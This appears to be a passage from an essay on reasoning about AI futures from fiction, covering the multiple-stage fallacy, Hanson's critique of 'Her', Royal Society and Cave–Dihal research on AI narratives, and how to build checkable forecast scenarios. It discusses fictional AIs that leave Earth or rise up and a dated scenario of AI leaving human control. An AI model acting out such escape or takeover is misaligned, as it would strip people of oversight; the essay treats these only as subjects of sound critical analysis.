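Yudkowsky has criticised a well-known forecast for getting this wrong. According to *The multiple stage fallacy*, the statistician Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of less than 2%. After Trump passed the first four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have given the later stages more than 50%.

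Yudkowsky also warned, in a passage that *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes, that people can make anything seem almost impossible by splitting it into enough stages. For instance, someone could divide "the AI is able to leave" into mining, manufacturing, launching and surviving in space. If they gave each stage a 50% chance, their estimate for the whole story would fall from 3% to 0.4%, although nothing about the future had changed.

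A low product therefore doesn't refute the story. Five yes-or-no claims have 32 possible combinations, and the average chance of each is also about 3%. With these numbers, the departure story would be no less likely than a typical rival story with as much detail. But the other 31 combinations, hardly any of which have been made into popular films, would together have a 97% chance.

### Generalising from fiction

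When Yudkowsky tried to talk to people about advanced AI, more than half the time they began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He explained why this was a mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

A forecaster can give several outcomes with a probability for each, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in details as small as the colour of a character's earrings. Yudkowsky thought viewers treated *The Terminator* more like a historical case, as if its events had happened on another planet much like Earth and might happen again here. He didn't think they literally believed it, since nobody hid in a shelter on the date of the film's nuclear war.

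Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character from one of Vernor Vinge's novels to show how little brain-computer interfaces would add to intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional man's injuries. Vinge's opinion might be evidence, because he had thought hard about the subject, but he chose what happened to the character to suit the novel.

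A film can also mislead people who reject its answer but accept its question. Someone who asks whether AI will destroy us, as in *The Terminator*, or leave us, as in *Her*, overlooks the possibilities that AI stays and runs most of the economy, or that it does what its owners tell it. Yudkowsky argued that most of the work in answering such an open question is finding which possibilities deserve attention.

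His argument doesn't show that any particular story is false. Fiction can describe a real possibility, and an author may have good reasons for expecting it. We can state and test those reasons without the story.

### Her and the missing economy

Robin Hanson wrote *Her Isn't Realistic* because he kept hearing people praise the film *Her* as a realistic portrayal of AI. In the film, Theodore pays a small amount for an AI far more powerful than most human minds, but mainly chats with it. He doesn't have it do his job, and he and his friends still earn good money for work that the AIs could presumably do. Then the AIs all leave and refuse to let copies of themselves stay behind.

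Hanson compared this to a version of *Titanic* in which the iceberg makes a hole in the ship, the passengers walk around the hole and enjoy the fresh air, and nobody worries about sinking.

The lack of disruption in the film could be partly realistic. The story takes place over months, and companies often need much longer to reorganise around a new technology. But if an AI that thinks better than most employees cost so little, employers would at least be trying to use it, and their staff would be talking about it. The film depicts an enormous change in AI but leaves out nearly all the consequences, so we can't learn much from it about what they would be.

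Hanson preferred Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), in which robots take people's jobs and improve gradually, although he noted that the robots never seem to need power.

Spike Jonze, who wrote and directed *Her*, didn't present it as a forecast. He consulted no computer scientists while writing the script, according to Popular Science's *Her Is the Smartest Movie About Artificial Intelligence In Years*. When the magazine asked if he had deliberately avoided the cliché of the evil robot, he said he was trying to write "a relationship movie". The reviewer still found Samantha realistic, especially in her complete lack of interest in conquering people. That view of AI may be sensible, but the film adds no evidence for it.

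### What a plot needs

Writers need characters that an audience can follow. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which drew on workshops with more than 150 experts, found that storytelling favours human actors in human dramas, and that film and television also need characters with bodies. *Position* (2024) reports that Saffari and colleagues found 74 of the 108 AI robots they studied in highly rated science-fiction films were humanoid. Samantha has no body, but she has a human voice and falls in love.

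A superintelligence is an awkward character to keep in such a story because it could solve most of the other characters' problems, and no human writer can show what it is thinking. The film becomes a war story if the superintelligence takes over, and there may be no story left if it stays and helps because, as the Royal Society report points out, a world where nothing goes wrong is dull to read about.

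Sending the AI away solves all of these problems. The writer doesn't have to describe its later thoughts or where it goes. The human characters survive to feel the loss, in a city that looks much as it did before, and the film can end.

The needs of the plot explain several odd features of the ending of *Her*. The AIs change within weeks because the film lasts only two hours. They all leave together because Theodore would still have a relationship to work out if one copy of Samantha stayed. Earth is intact because the film ends with two people on a roof.

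Writers would have these reasons to end a story with the AIs leaving whether or not real AIs were likely to leave, so the ending's popularity is very weak evidence that they will. These reasons don't make a real departure less likely, either.

The same goes for stories in which AI attacks. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thought such an extinction might be much more likely than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

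Even serious readers can forget that an idea from fiction is a plot device. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the literary scholar Kanta Dihal calls Asimov's laws of robotics "a storytelling device", yet a 100-page US Navy report referred to them.

Some fictional AIs are hardly about AI. *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (Hermann, 2024) interprets machine rulers such as Skynet in *The Terminator* partly as metaphors for oppressive governments. The 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaced the novel's human rulers with an AI. Much of *Her* would still make sense if Samantha were a woman who outgrew her boyfriend and moved away.

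### Hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal studied English-language stories about intelligent machines and sorted them into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live forever | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human |
| Ease: AI does the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI is the perfect friend | Alienation: people prefer AI to each other |
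| Dominance: AI strengthens our side's military | Uprising: AI becomes more powerful than us |

Departure isn't one of the eight, but *Her* begins with the hope for a perfect friend. In the summary of a lecture, Dihal explains that such hopes are unstable because a machine able to fulfil them would need qualities that also let it choose not to. Samantha is worth loving because she has a mind of her own, which also makes her able to leave. This explains well why the ending feels right, but it is about what people want from a companion, not whether a real AI would leave.

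In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about the eight ideas. Even the perfect friend, which the researchers had meant as a hope, worried 30% of respondents and excited only 11%. The idea of an uprising was familiar to 44%, while 30% thought an uprising likely and 16% thought it unlikely.

The survey can't show that films caused these expectations. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI in their own words, which the researchers considered too few to draw conclusions from.

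### What makes a scenario useful

Tversky and Kahneman still saw a use for scenarios. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that people shouldn't use them as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is that a scenario can make an outcome with one smooth path seem more likely than an equally likely outcome that could happen in many different ways. For example, an AI could remain on Earth for dozens of reasons, and no single story covers them all.

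Writing out a sequence of events can also expose assumptions that a summary hides. A writer who describes in detail how an AI leaves Earth, for example, has to explain how it gets new chips when its old ones wear out. Hanson found the flaw in *Her* this way, by asking what Theodore's employer would do.

Stories can prepare people for surprises too. According to the Royal Society report, some people who worked through the debates about nuclear power think frightening stories about it helped make safety part of the industry's culture early on. A hospital manager might watch *Her* and ask what the staff would do if every AI system stopped working one evening. A plan for that would help in an ordinary breakdown, even if no AI ever leaves.

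The report recommends a range of credible scenarios, so that the public can discuss several possible futures. To be useful as a forecast, each scenario also needs dates and quantities that somebody can check. *Her* includes exact numbers, such as the 8,316 others Samantha is talking to, but nobody could check them against a later measurement.

Someone could turn the departure story into a proper scenario. With invented dates, it might predict that:

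- by the end of 2028, AI does all the research at one company without human help;
- by 2032, robots in space make half of their own replacement parts, measured by weight;
- by 2036, the AI no longer uses any computer on Earth.

If nobody has made a chip in space by 2032, readers will know that the ability to leave Earth is behind schedule, even if AI research has gone as predicted. The scenario should also describe what happens if the robots still need supplies from Earth, and give a probability for each branch. Its author then has to grade the predictions later, as *AI 2027* has done with its own.

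Dates and quantities make a story more vivid, which may make it seem more probable than it is. *AI 2027* carries this risk as much as any film does. Readers can guard against it by estimating how likely each step is, assuming the earlier ones had happened, before judging how likely the whole story is.
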